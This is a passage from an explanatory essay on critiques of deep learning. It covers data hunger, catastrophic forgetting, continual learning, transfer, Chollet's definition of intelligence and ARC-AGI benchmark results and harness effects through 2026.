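The first of Marcus's ten concerns is data hunger. This is a complaint about sample efficiency, or how few examples, or how little experience, a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Critics now complain at least as often about limited continual learning, the ability to acquire lasting new knowledge and skill after training without losing the old.

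In-context learning can look like learning from few examples or learning after deployment. A model learns in context when it adapts to examples or instructions in its input without any change to its weights. If it deciphers a message in an invented code after reading three worked examples, it seems to have learned from only those three, but it had already been trained on trillions of words. It can also seem to have learned a user's name permanently when it recalls the name forty messages later, but the name is stored only in that conversation.

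### One character, and 924 hours of Frostbite

Marcus wrote that deep learning "works best when there are thousands, millions or even billions of training examples". He contrasted this with his own experiments, in which seven-month-old infants learned abstract, language-like rules from a few unlabelled examples in two minutes. He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton's worry that the standard image networks might face "exponential inefficiencies that may lead to their demise", because they needed so many labelled pictures to recognise objects from new viewpoints.

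The best measurements came from cognitive scientists. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) began with handwriting. The standard collection of handwritten digits gives a program 6,000 training images of each digit, and the best networks misread only 0.2% of new ones, which is close to human accuracy. But a person who sees an unfamiliar character once can recognise it in other people's handwriting, draw new versions of it, split it into strokes and invent further characters in the same style. Lake and two colleagues had already made some progress on this challenge with a program that represented characters as sequences of pen strokes, so even then the difficulty depended on the method.

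The paper's other case was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes before time runs out. DeepMind's Atari network trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, and still scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after about two hours of practice. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the gamer's score, but learned slowly. One of them played little better than at random after two hours and had reached only 19% after 116 hours. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then matched the professional within 15 to 20 minutes of practice.

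Lake and colleagues suspected that people learn so fast because they build a model of the game, including what the objects are, what they do and what the player is trying to achieve. Later work on Atari fits that idea. EfficientZero, a program published in 2021, learned to predict how each game would respond to its moves and used the predictions to plan. After two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 games was slightly above the human benchmark. It still did worse than people on some games, and it had to learn each game from scratch. Even so, the gap of several hundred to one was specific to the networks of 2015, and better methods closed much of it without a general-purpose model.

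### How predicting text led to learning from a few examples

Self-supervised pretraining addressed the part of the complaint about labels, because the text itself contains the right answers. It did not reduce the number of examples. Developers no longer had to label them, so they trained on far more.

Training networks to predict the next word also enabled them to pick up new tasks from a few examples, which the critics had not expected. Suppose a web page lists English words, each followed by its French translation. A network can predict the next French word much better if it detects from the earlier lines that the page is a translation list. The same holds for tables, quizzes, recipes and computer code. Training therefore strengthens whatever parts of the network detect a pattern in the text so far and continue it, and the network uses those same parts when a user types three examples of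 a new task.

Let θ stand for a model's weights, E for a few examples, x for a new question and y for the answer. Conventional training uses E to change θ into new weights θ′, and the model then answers according to p(y | x; θ′). In-context learning leaves θ unchanged, and the model answers according to p(y | E, x; θ). Slow training over trillions of tokens has produced a model that can learn quickly from a few lines of text. Lake and colleagues had listed "learning-to-learn" among the ingredients that machines lacked, and models acquired a form of it by training to predict text, although nobody had designed it in.

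In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, such as that of a "schmister", a sister aged between 10 and 21. Current language models do this easily, because the definition can go into the input. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, using invented facts such as the existence of a metal that melts when it cools below −10 °C. Under lenient marking, the model answered 4% of their questions correctly without the relevant fact and 91% with one sentence stating it in the input.

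### A child's words and a model's tokens

A count of the examples a learner needs should include its earlier practice. Since 2023 researchers have run an annual contest, the BabyLM challenge, to train language models on about as much language as a child gets. Its larger standard track allows up to 100 million words, and *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the contest's word limits as developmentally realistic. For a ten-year-old, 100 million is a generous figure, equal to about 27,000 words a day from birth.

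Most leading developers no longer publish how much text they train on, but Alibaba gave a figure of about 36 trillion tokens for the Qwen3 models that it released in 2025. At the usual rate for English of three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words:

27,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 270,000.

The model was therefore trained on about 270,000 times as many words as the child heard. This ratio is rough, because Qwen3's text includes many languages and a lot of computer code, and a child in a quiet household may hear half as many words or fewer. But no reasonable correction closes the gap. Even a model trained on one trillion words would have had 10,000 times as many as the child.

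The ratio also leaves out what children learn from seeing and touching the things people talk about, and from getting replies when they speak. It also leaves out how much more the model got from the much larger amount of text it needed. The model can write working software and summarise a medical paper in several languages, which no ten-year-old can do.

### Training on a child's share

BabyLM tests how much a network can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. The smaller standard track allows 10 million words of text, and the larger allows 100 million. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), entrants may go through the text up to ten times and use as much computation as they like. An entry in the larger track can thus process a billion words in total.

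In 2025 the organisers ranked entries separately on language tasks and on resemblance to people. The winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and it adjusted which words it hid as training went on. Researchers test such models on things that young children learn: how to tell a grammatical sentence from a nearly identical ungrammatical one, basic facts about the world, and how to keep track of objects that a text moves around. An excellent result would show that a model can learn grammar from far fewer than a trillion words, but it would be little evidence of whether a model could learn to program from 100 million.

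The contest matches the amount of language a child hears better than the kind. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first edition's collections was developmentally plausible. It also cites a finding that speech addressed to children does not consistently help networks learn grammar in English, French or German. The 2026 edition, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), keeps the two word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

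### Whether pretraining stands in for evolution

Whether 270,000 to 1 is a fair comparison depends on what pretraining corresponds to in a person. Many defenders of current methods compare it to evolution. A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper had similarly objected that human Frostbite players arrive with years of experience of related problems, while the network is "starting completely from scratch". Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and machines that learn like people shouldn't either. Pretraining gives machines that kind of prior. If it corresponds to evolution and early childhood, the fair comparison is between an already pretrained model and an adult when both face something new. On many tasks that people can put into words, the model then needs as few examples as the adult.

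The comparison is imperfect because evolution supplies only part of what pretraining does. Genes do not record what people learn during their lives, so no child inherits the vocabulary of English or the history of Rome. Genes can specify the layout of a brain and some early dispositions, such as the expectation that objects are solid and go on existing, which Lake and colleagues describe in infants. A ten-year-old has learned everything else she knows within ten years. Pretraining has to supply both the dispositions and the knowledge, so evolution accounts for only part of the gap, and nobody knows how large a part.

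*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) identifies a problem with using BabyLM to test whether children need an innate grammar. If a network learned grammar from a child's share of text, that would suggest children can do without an innate grammar, but only if the network had none built in. With so little data, a model's behaviour depends mostly on its inductive bias, meaning the leanings that its architecture, training procedure and starting weights give it before it sees any text. A successful entry may therefore have innate structure of its own, which its designers put there while trying to win.

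AI Impacts listed innate knowledge and data hunger as separate arguments against current methods, though it credited both to the same passage of Marcus. They are closely related, because a learner with less built in needs more data. Pretraining relies on extreme amounts of data, which works as long as there is enough. The argument on AI Impacts' list was that there would not be enough, whereas Marcus wrote only that deep learning is often not ideal where data are limited.

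The supply of data turned out to be large enough for reading, writing and programming. It is much less certain that there is enough for skills that leave few written traces, such as handling objects. Where data are plentiful, inefficiency mainly makes training more expensive, and developers pay most of that expense once. If N words of pretraining serve K tasks, and each task then needs n more words, the average number of words per task is N/K + n. The first term is negligible when K is large enough. Schools cannot spread the cost of education this way, because what one child has learned cannot be copied to another.

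The criticism that deep learning needs too much data has been partly answered. Pretrained models can learn many new tasks from a few examples or a definition, which critics said deep learning could not do, but their training still takes at least ten thousand times as many words as a child hears.

### Why new training erases old skills

A network's knowledge is spread across its weights, and the same weights serve many purposes. Suppose a developer trains a network on task A until it does well, and then trains it on task B alone:

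1. The training procedure measures the network's errors on B and adjusts the weights to reduce them.
2. Many of those weights also contributed to the right answers on A.
3. No examples of A are present, so damage to A does not count as an error and nothing corrects it.
4. After enough adjustments, the network gives different answers on A, and the skill has gone.

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, because the loss is so sudden and thorough. Let Δ be the total change that training on B makes to the weights. Training on A had already brought the error on A to a low point, so a small move away from there raises it by about

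½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where H is a matrix that records how steeply the error on A rises in each direction. The network keeps its old skill if Δ is small, or if it runs in directions in which H is nearly flat. Ordinary training on B does nothing to ensure either.

Catastrophic forgetting appeared in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, it is just as inevitable in modern language models. People also forget, but gradually. The article attributes the difference to a division of labour in the brain. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, which keeps the memories from overwriting each other, while the neocortex adjusts slowly, rather like an artificial network.

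IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the remedies for forgetting into three families. Replay mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training, so that errors on the earlier task count again. Regularisation limits changes to important weights, and its best-known example is DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation of 2017. The third family adds capacity for each new skill. Pretraining avoids most of the problem because developers mix all the subjects together, but they need all the data at the start. Scaling does not appear to solve the problem either. *CLaaS* (2026) cites research in which forgetting got worse as language models grew.

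### Why developers freeze the weights

Besides forgetting, safety testing is another reason the models people use have fixed weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual process using an imaginary coding assistant. Its developers train it, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it, and users then work with the frozen version for months. If the assistant kept learning, it would drift from the system the evaluators had tested.

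After a model is released, it gains a benchmark report, a security review, other companies' integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all tied to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls undermining these checks the main drawback of learning after release, ahead of the price of computation. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file, though it marks one of the eight steps in its argument as open. Even if the method works, an unchanged file offers limited reassurance, because reviewers approve a model's behavior, and learning is meant to change that behavior. Gabe Goodhart, an AI systems architect at IBM, made the related point in IBM's article that a model that learned continuously might behave differently for different users.

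### What notes, search and long inputs can replace

Developers work around frozen weights by storing new knowledge outside the model and adding it to the input when needed. A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, may be long enough to hold an entire codebase. Retrieval systems search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the input. Assistants also save notes on their users or their own work and read them later.

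These methods work well for separate facts, as the 91% score for Qwen3-4B suggests. They also have advantages over human memory, since people can inspect, correct or delete a note. But they don't turn experience into skill. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post on LessWrong, compares the result to anterograde amnesia, in which patients cannot form new lasting memories. An employee with that condition and a perfect diary could carry on working, but would have to reread the diary every morning, and after six months it would be long.

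*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested how far notes can go. It compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, some of which change the weights and some only the prompt. In one test, the model faced three unrelated tasks in a row: using software tools, answering questions about company finances and answering questions about biology. To measure forgetting over K stages, the paper uses backward transfer:

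BWT = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ (R(K,k) − R(k,k)), summed over k from 1 to K − 1.

R(k,k) is the accuracy on stage k just after the model has learned it, and R(K,k) is the accuracy on the same stage at the end. A negative result means forgetting.

A method called GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the best version, raised accuracy on finance by almost 40%. Nearly all of that gain disappeared when GEPA then rewrote the instructions for biology. Rewriting a prompt can therefore cause something like catastrophic forgetting too, because instructions rewritten for biology may no longer suit finance. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It retrained the weights using the model's previous version as a teacher, which kept the new version from drifting too far.

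Notes did better when an agent carried out a chain of actions in web applications. A running playbook raised its success rate at every chain length, although the rate still fell as the chains got longer. The paper concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most of the situations it tested. But Qwen3-8B is a small model, and larger ones may make better use of their notes.

### A memory score of zero

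The best-known measurement of this limit comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score AI on ten broad abilities, weighted equally, from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. The co-authors include Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, who had often disagreed about deep learning.

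| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the only ability on which both models scored zero. The tests check, for example, whether a system can recall the name of someone it met yesterday, summarise the ending of a draft it read the day before, or apply an accounting format that colleagues agreed on earlier in the week. An assistant that could search its old conversations might manage some of this. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such methods as "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness.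 They argue that relying on long inputs takes a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention, and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

The total score is harder to interpret than the zero for memory storage. A system that was perfect at everything else and could store nothing would score 90%, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that it would have a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent, and objects to the equal weights for that reason. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also uses geometric means, which multiply the scores instead of adding them, so one zero makes the result zero or close to it. The same memory failure can therefore lower a system's score by a tenth or by nearly all of it, depending on the method. Evidence from psychology cannot settle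 which method is right for a machine whose makers can retrain it every few months.

### Writing to the weights in 2026

O'Neill and Kirkby's team also tried to teach Qwen3-4B their invented facts permanently, by changing its weights. They trained it on twenty facts, one after another, and then asked about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when training had repeated the same statement of each fact in two fixed formats. It answered 46% correctly when training had used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The model had scored 91% with just one sentence stating the fact in its input, but that test was marked less strictly, so the 46% and 91% scores are not directly comparable.

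Whether the model retained a fact depended on how O'Neill and colleagues taught the later facts, and hardly at all on how they had taught the fact itself. Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the earlier ones by 37.6 percentage points. Lost facts were not completely overwritten. When the model failed every question about a fact, it still typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to the original statement. The team also tried to stop the updates from interfering with each other by pushing them into separate directions, but this made little difference to accuracy.

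Others are changing the learning process itself. *CLaaS* updates a model's weights from the feedback it gets in use and rehearses earlier experiences to limit forgetting. Google's Nested Learning updates different parts of a network at different speeds, so that some change with the immediate input and others hardly change at all. Its prototype, Hope, beat a standard design on several language tests, but Goodhart said the results did not resolve forgetting. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a larger redesign that Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed in March 2026. One component would learn by observing, another by acting, and a third would decide when to use each.

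*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that an open model with 27 billion weights improved itself without conventional training. Given its own marked answers and access to its weights, the model identified what was going wrong and edited the weights directly, which made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that damaged them, which suggests that scale may help here even if it makes ordinary forgetting worse. One successful repair does not amount to continual learning, which would require hundreds of edits in a row that preserve the earlier gains.

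Forecasters disagree about how long that will take. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that researchers would not solve within the next few years. Two months later Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was less difficult than it seemed. Transformer quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The year's published experiments fall well short of that, though companies may have unpublished results.

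Neither Marcus's ten concerns nor the AI Impacts list named continual learning as a separate limit. Researchers had known about forgetting for decades, so critics did not invent this limit to replace complaints that had failed, but it matters more now that models can do so much else. It is also a weaker argument for a distant AGI than Patel's remark suggests. Developers can collect data from deployment, retrain, and release a new version, so each generation can learn what the previous one could not. Retraining is slow, however, and doesn't help a model that has to master an unfamiliar job within a week.

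Continual learning remains a limitation. Deployed models have fixed weights, and external notes preserve facts better than skills. In an experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, even with the best method, the model retained less than half of what it had been taught after only twenty facts.

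## Transfer to new tasks

Critics in the 2010s thought that most machine learning lacked transfer, the ability to use what a system learned on one task to do or learn another. A program could lack transfer, and so be useless outside the tasks it had practised, even if it learned from a handful of examples and forgot nothing.

A system's training distribution is the range of cases from which its training examples came, along with their frequencies. Training lowers the system's average error over this distribution. If new cases come from the same distribution, the system only has to generalise within it, and a test on examples held back from training predicts fairly well how the system will do. If they come from a different distribution, the system has to generalise beyond its training distribution, and low average error on the training distribution does not guarantee low error on the new cases.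 For a program trained to recognise dogs in outdoor photographs, another outdoor photograph is within the training distribution, but a pencil sketch is outside it.

The word "transfer" is used for tasks that differ widely in difficulty. The easiest is a slightly changed version of a familiar task, such as a video game with a wall in a new place. A new task of a known kind is harder, as when someone who plays many board games learns another. A task of an unknown kind is the hardest, and the learner may even have to work out what counts as success. Whether a kind is known depends on what the learner has already met, so developers can make an unknown kind familiar by training the learner on similar tasks.

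### Breakout with the paddle moved

The best-known evidence concerned the easiest case. In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained an agent on the standard game for 200,000 frames and then had it play altered versions without further practice. The agent used A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method in which several copies of an agent play at once and pool what they learn. The researchers compared it with a program of their own, the Schema Network, which had trained on a smaller version of the game. These are the average scores per game:

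| Change to the game | A3C, screen image only | A3C, image plus labelled objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle raised by a few pixels | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| One group of bricks, which moves when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

A3C learns a policy that maps what is on the screen directly to a button press. Raising the paddle changes the screen, so the old mapping no longer fits. The Schema Network learns small rules about what happens when objects meet, and works backwards from a reward to the moves that would produce it. Those rules still hold when the layout changes, so it has nothing to relearn.

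The comparison has weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues give no A3C score for the standard game in these results, so the table doesn't show how far its play fell. Their 200,000 frames were also a thousandth of the number DeepMind's Atari network had needed to reach its poor score at Frostbite. The Schema Network received a ready-made list of the objects on the screen, and A3C did better with the raised paddle when it had the same information, though its scores varied enormously from game to game. On the other hand, the A3C figures average only the best two of five training runs, so they overstate its typical performance. The experiment is good evidence that this agent had learned to play one layout rather than how the ball and paddle behave, but much weaker evidence for the claim that the argument from limits depends on, which is that no neural network could learn how they behave.

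Progressive Networks were already a partial remedy. They freeze the network trained on one task, add a new network for the next task, and connect the two so that the new network can use what the old one learned. But when Kansky and colleagues moved such a system from ordinary Breakout to the version with the middle wall, it still needed a lot of extra practice. The number of weights also grows with the square of the number of tasks.

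### Separate players for separate games

DeepMind's researchers removed the parts of their game-playing programs that they had designed for one game, so that the same learning method could work for many.

AlphaZero used one method for its three board games, but its designers still supplied the rules it used to look ahead and chose how to represent the board and moves for each game. MuZero, introduced in 2019, looked ahead without the rules. It learned to predict the rewards and likely outcome of a series of moves, and searched through those predictions. The same method matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

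Neither AlphaZero nor MuZero carried its skill from one game to another. DeepMind trained a new MuZero network for each game, so a network that had mastered chess was no help with shogi. For StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information, the company built another system, AlphaStar. AlphaZero and MuZero showed that one method could produce many narrow systems, which was real progress, but critics were right that this was not transfer.

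### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google and already a published critic of the idea of an intelligence explosion, built a definition of intelligence around this complaint. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. What matters, in his view, is how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. The definition has four parts:

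- Scope is the range of tasks over which someone measures the system.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system's knowledge and practice have already covered.
- Priors are what the system knows before it starts to practise.
- Experience is the practice it then gets.

Without its weighting terms, Chollet's formula for a system that reaches a given level of skill is roughly

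intelligence = average over the scope of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

If two programs play chess equally well and know equally little at the start, the one that learned from a thousand games is more intelligent than the one that needed forty million. The formula is useful for thinking about intelligence but can't be used to measure it, because it defines its quantities by the length of the shortest program that would produce a given result, and no general procedure can find that length.

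Critics have called the definition too narrow in two ways. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests built on the definition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

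The definition also penalizes pretraining heavily. The trillions of words a language model is trained on must count as either priors or experience, and both are in the denominator, so a model could master any new job in an afternoon and still get a low score. That score may correctly reflect how good a learner the model is, but someone who wants to know whether machines will soon do most human work has little reason to count the size of the training set against it.

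### One puzzle, from examples to rule

Chollet published a test alongside his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only basic knowledge that people acquire very early, such as that objects hold together and shapes can be symmetrical.

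In one of the public puzzles, every input is a grid of three cells by three and every output is nine by nine. In one example, with "#" for a coloured cell and "." for a black one, the pair looks like this:

```
Input        Output

# . #        # . # . . . # . #
. . .        . . . . . . . . .
. # .        . # . . . . . # .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
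             . . . # . # . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . # . . . .
```

The output is three times as wide and three times as high, so a natural first guess is that every cell has grown into a solid block. That fails, because the blocks contain a pattern. The pattern is the input itself, which suggests a second guess, that the output consists of nine copies of the input. That fails too, since only three of the nine blocks contain a copy. Those three are at the top left, top right and bottom middle, exactly where the input has its coloured cells. The rule is therefore to put a copy of the whole input wherever the input has a coloured cell and to leave the rest black. If I is the input, O the output, and all four indices run from 0 to 2, then

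O(3i + k, 3j + l) = I(k, l) if I(i, j) is coloured, and black otherwise.

The solver checks this rule against the other examples and then applies it to the test grid. That grid has six coloured cells, so the answer contains six copies. Memorising this rule won't help with the next puzzle, which has a different one. But the format stays the same, so ARC-AGI-1 tests new tasks of a known kind.

### The ARC-AGI record

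Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on the puzzles and tests commercial models. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives much of the history. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry of 2024 reached 53.5% by training further on each puzzle's examples during the test. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%.

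The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It has the same format but needs several steps of reasoning, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games, followed in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the aim. The games are an attempt to test tasks of a kind the player doesn't know in advance.

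| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 2 | Leading models | About 3% |
| December 2025 | 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 92.5% |
| March 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | 3, Standard harness | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |
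| September 2026 | 3, Provider Adapter harness | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 99.9% |

In December 2025, ARC Prize also verified a score of 54% on version 2 for a system that the company Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The system cost $30 a task, compared with $2.20 for Opus 4.5. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on version 2 and 100% on version 3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the Standard harness for version 3, at 81.2%, according to a December press report by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

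A typical person would score below the human baseline of 100% for completion. Ten members of the public tried each game in version 3, and the foundation could include a game if at least two of them finished it. Many games had six or more finishers, but no one person had to finish every game.

The scores on version 3 are not the share of games solved, either. For each level, the foundation takes the middle player among the people who finished it and compares the number of actions:

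level score = (actions by the middle player ÷ actions by the machine)².

A machine that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and thinking between actions doesn't lower the score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the original baseline was the second-best of the ten players. On that stricter scale, the best model scored 0.37% at launch. The revised paper of April 2026 gives 0.50%.

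AI systems took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, about sixteen months on version 2, and less than six months on version 3. A score near zero was therefore a poor guide to how long they would keep failing. Part of the acceleration may have come from developers targeting the tests, but a critic who took scores below 1% in the spring of 2026 as a sign that success was far off would have been wrong by the autumn.

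### Two scores for one model

A harness is the software that connects a model to its task. In these games, it gives the model each new picture, passes the model's action to the game, and determines how much of its earlier thinking the model can still see.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the choice of harness made far more difference than the model's reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best run on the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 on the Standard harness.

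Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage made this mistake. OpenAI had already complained about Sol's score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done, and it got 38.3% with similar memory settings. The tripling in the title fits Sol's earlier 13.3% on the easier public games better than its 7.8% on the private ones, so the 38.3% and the 7.8% probably come from different sets of games.

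According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that general-purpose settings are fair if they were not developed for the benchmark and are available to all customers. He ruled out harnesses built to beat the test. Earlier results support this distinction. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result achieved without changing any model's weights. However, that result is self-reported and comes from the public games, where the foundation's own demonstration program scores 100% by replaying human moves.

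The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, since every model gets the same treatment. The Provider Adapter score is more informative for judging whether a machine can master an unfamiliar game. People playing the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and they would do worse with only written notes. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

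On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game across 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of earlier results, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

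### Whether training has absorbed the tests

These scores could have risen because models got better at unfamiliar tasks, or because developers made the tasks familiar. The foundation thinks the second explanation accounts for much of the progress on the first two versions of its test. A developer can ask a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically, and train it on the reasoning that worked. The hidden puzzles then resemble ones the model has practised, even if nobody leaked them.

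When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data. This makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that its answers came from practice on similar puzzles, though it doesn't prove it.

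Version 3 has stronger protection. Its designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, and they tested pairs of games by asking whether one short program could solve both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, they considered the games too similar. Early models also failed in a way that suggests the games were new to them. The foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how the models kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris, Pong and Breakout. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout and looked for the ball. This is the reverse of an error from 2017, when an agent failed to recognise Breakout after the paddle was moved.

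Developers could train later models with the test's format in mind. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of version 3 had become public. ARC Prize attributes the model's gain to stronger logical reasoning. But on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and only tied with two other models. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used.

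Scores across the versions also suggest that skill at one kind of puzzle carries over only partly to another. In September 2026 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open model, scored 94.5% on version 1, 72.9% on version 2 and 3.3% on version 3. The harsh scoring of version 3 exaggerates the gap, but if the grid puzzles had given the model a general ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, it should have done better at version 3's games.

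Narrow systems can also do well on ARC puzzles. ARC Prize gave a 2025 award to the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only about 7 million weights and scored about 45% on version 1. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 contest on version 2 reached 91.25%. Success on these puzzles therefore doesn't by itself show that a system is general. Astra's result is stronger evidence of generality because the same model also writes software and does mathematics.

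Suppose training really has absorbed most kinds of task. Let q be the share of the tasks a model meets that belong to kinds it has trained on, a its success rate on those, and b its success rate on all others. Its overall success rate is

qa + (1 − q)b.

If a model succeeds at 95% of familiar tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones, raising the share of tasks that are familiar from 50% to 90% lifts its overall success rate from 57.5% to 87.5%. Users would find the model much more general, although it had become no better at unfamiliar tasks. For most economic purposes they would be right, because an employer doesn't care whether the model is adapting or has practised many similar cases.

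The difference matters when the important tasks are the unfamiliar ones. Research often consists of problems that nobody has solved, so no collection of worked examples covers them. In its paper on version 3, the foundation says that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and if answers can be checked exactly. It says human reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by knowledge of the field. That is too strong, since a good lawyer who has never studied chemistry reasons badly about chemical reactions. But people can learn a new field without anyone first building a million practice problems for them. A system with wide coverage but without that ability would be general in a way that depends on developers to extend it.

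### Chollet and language models

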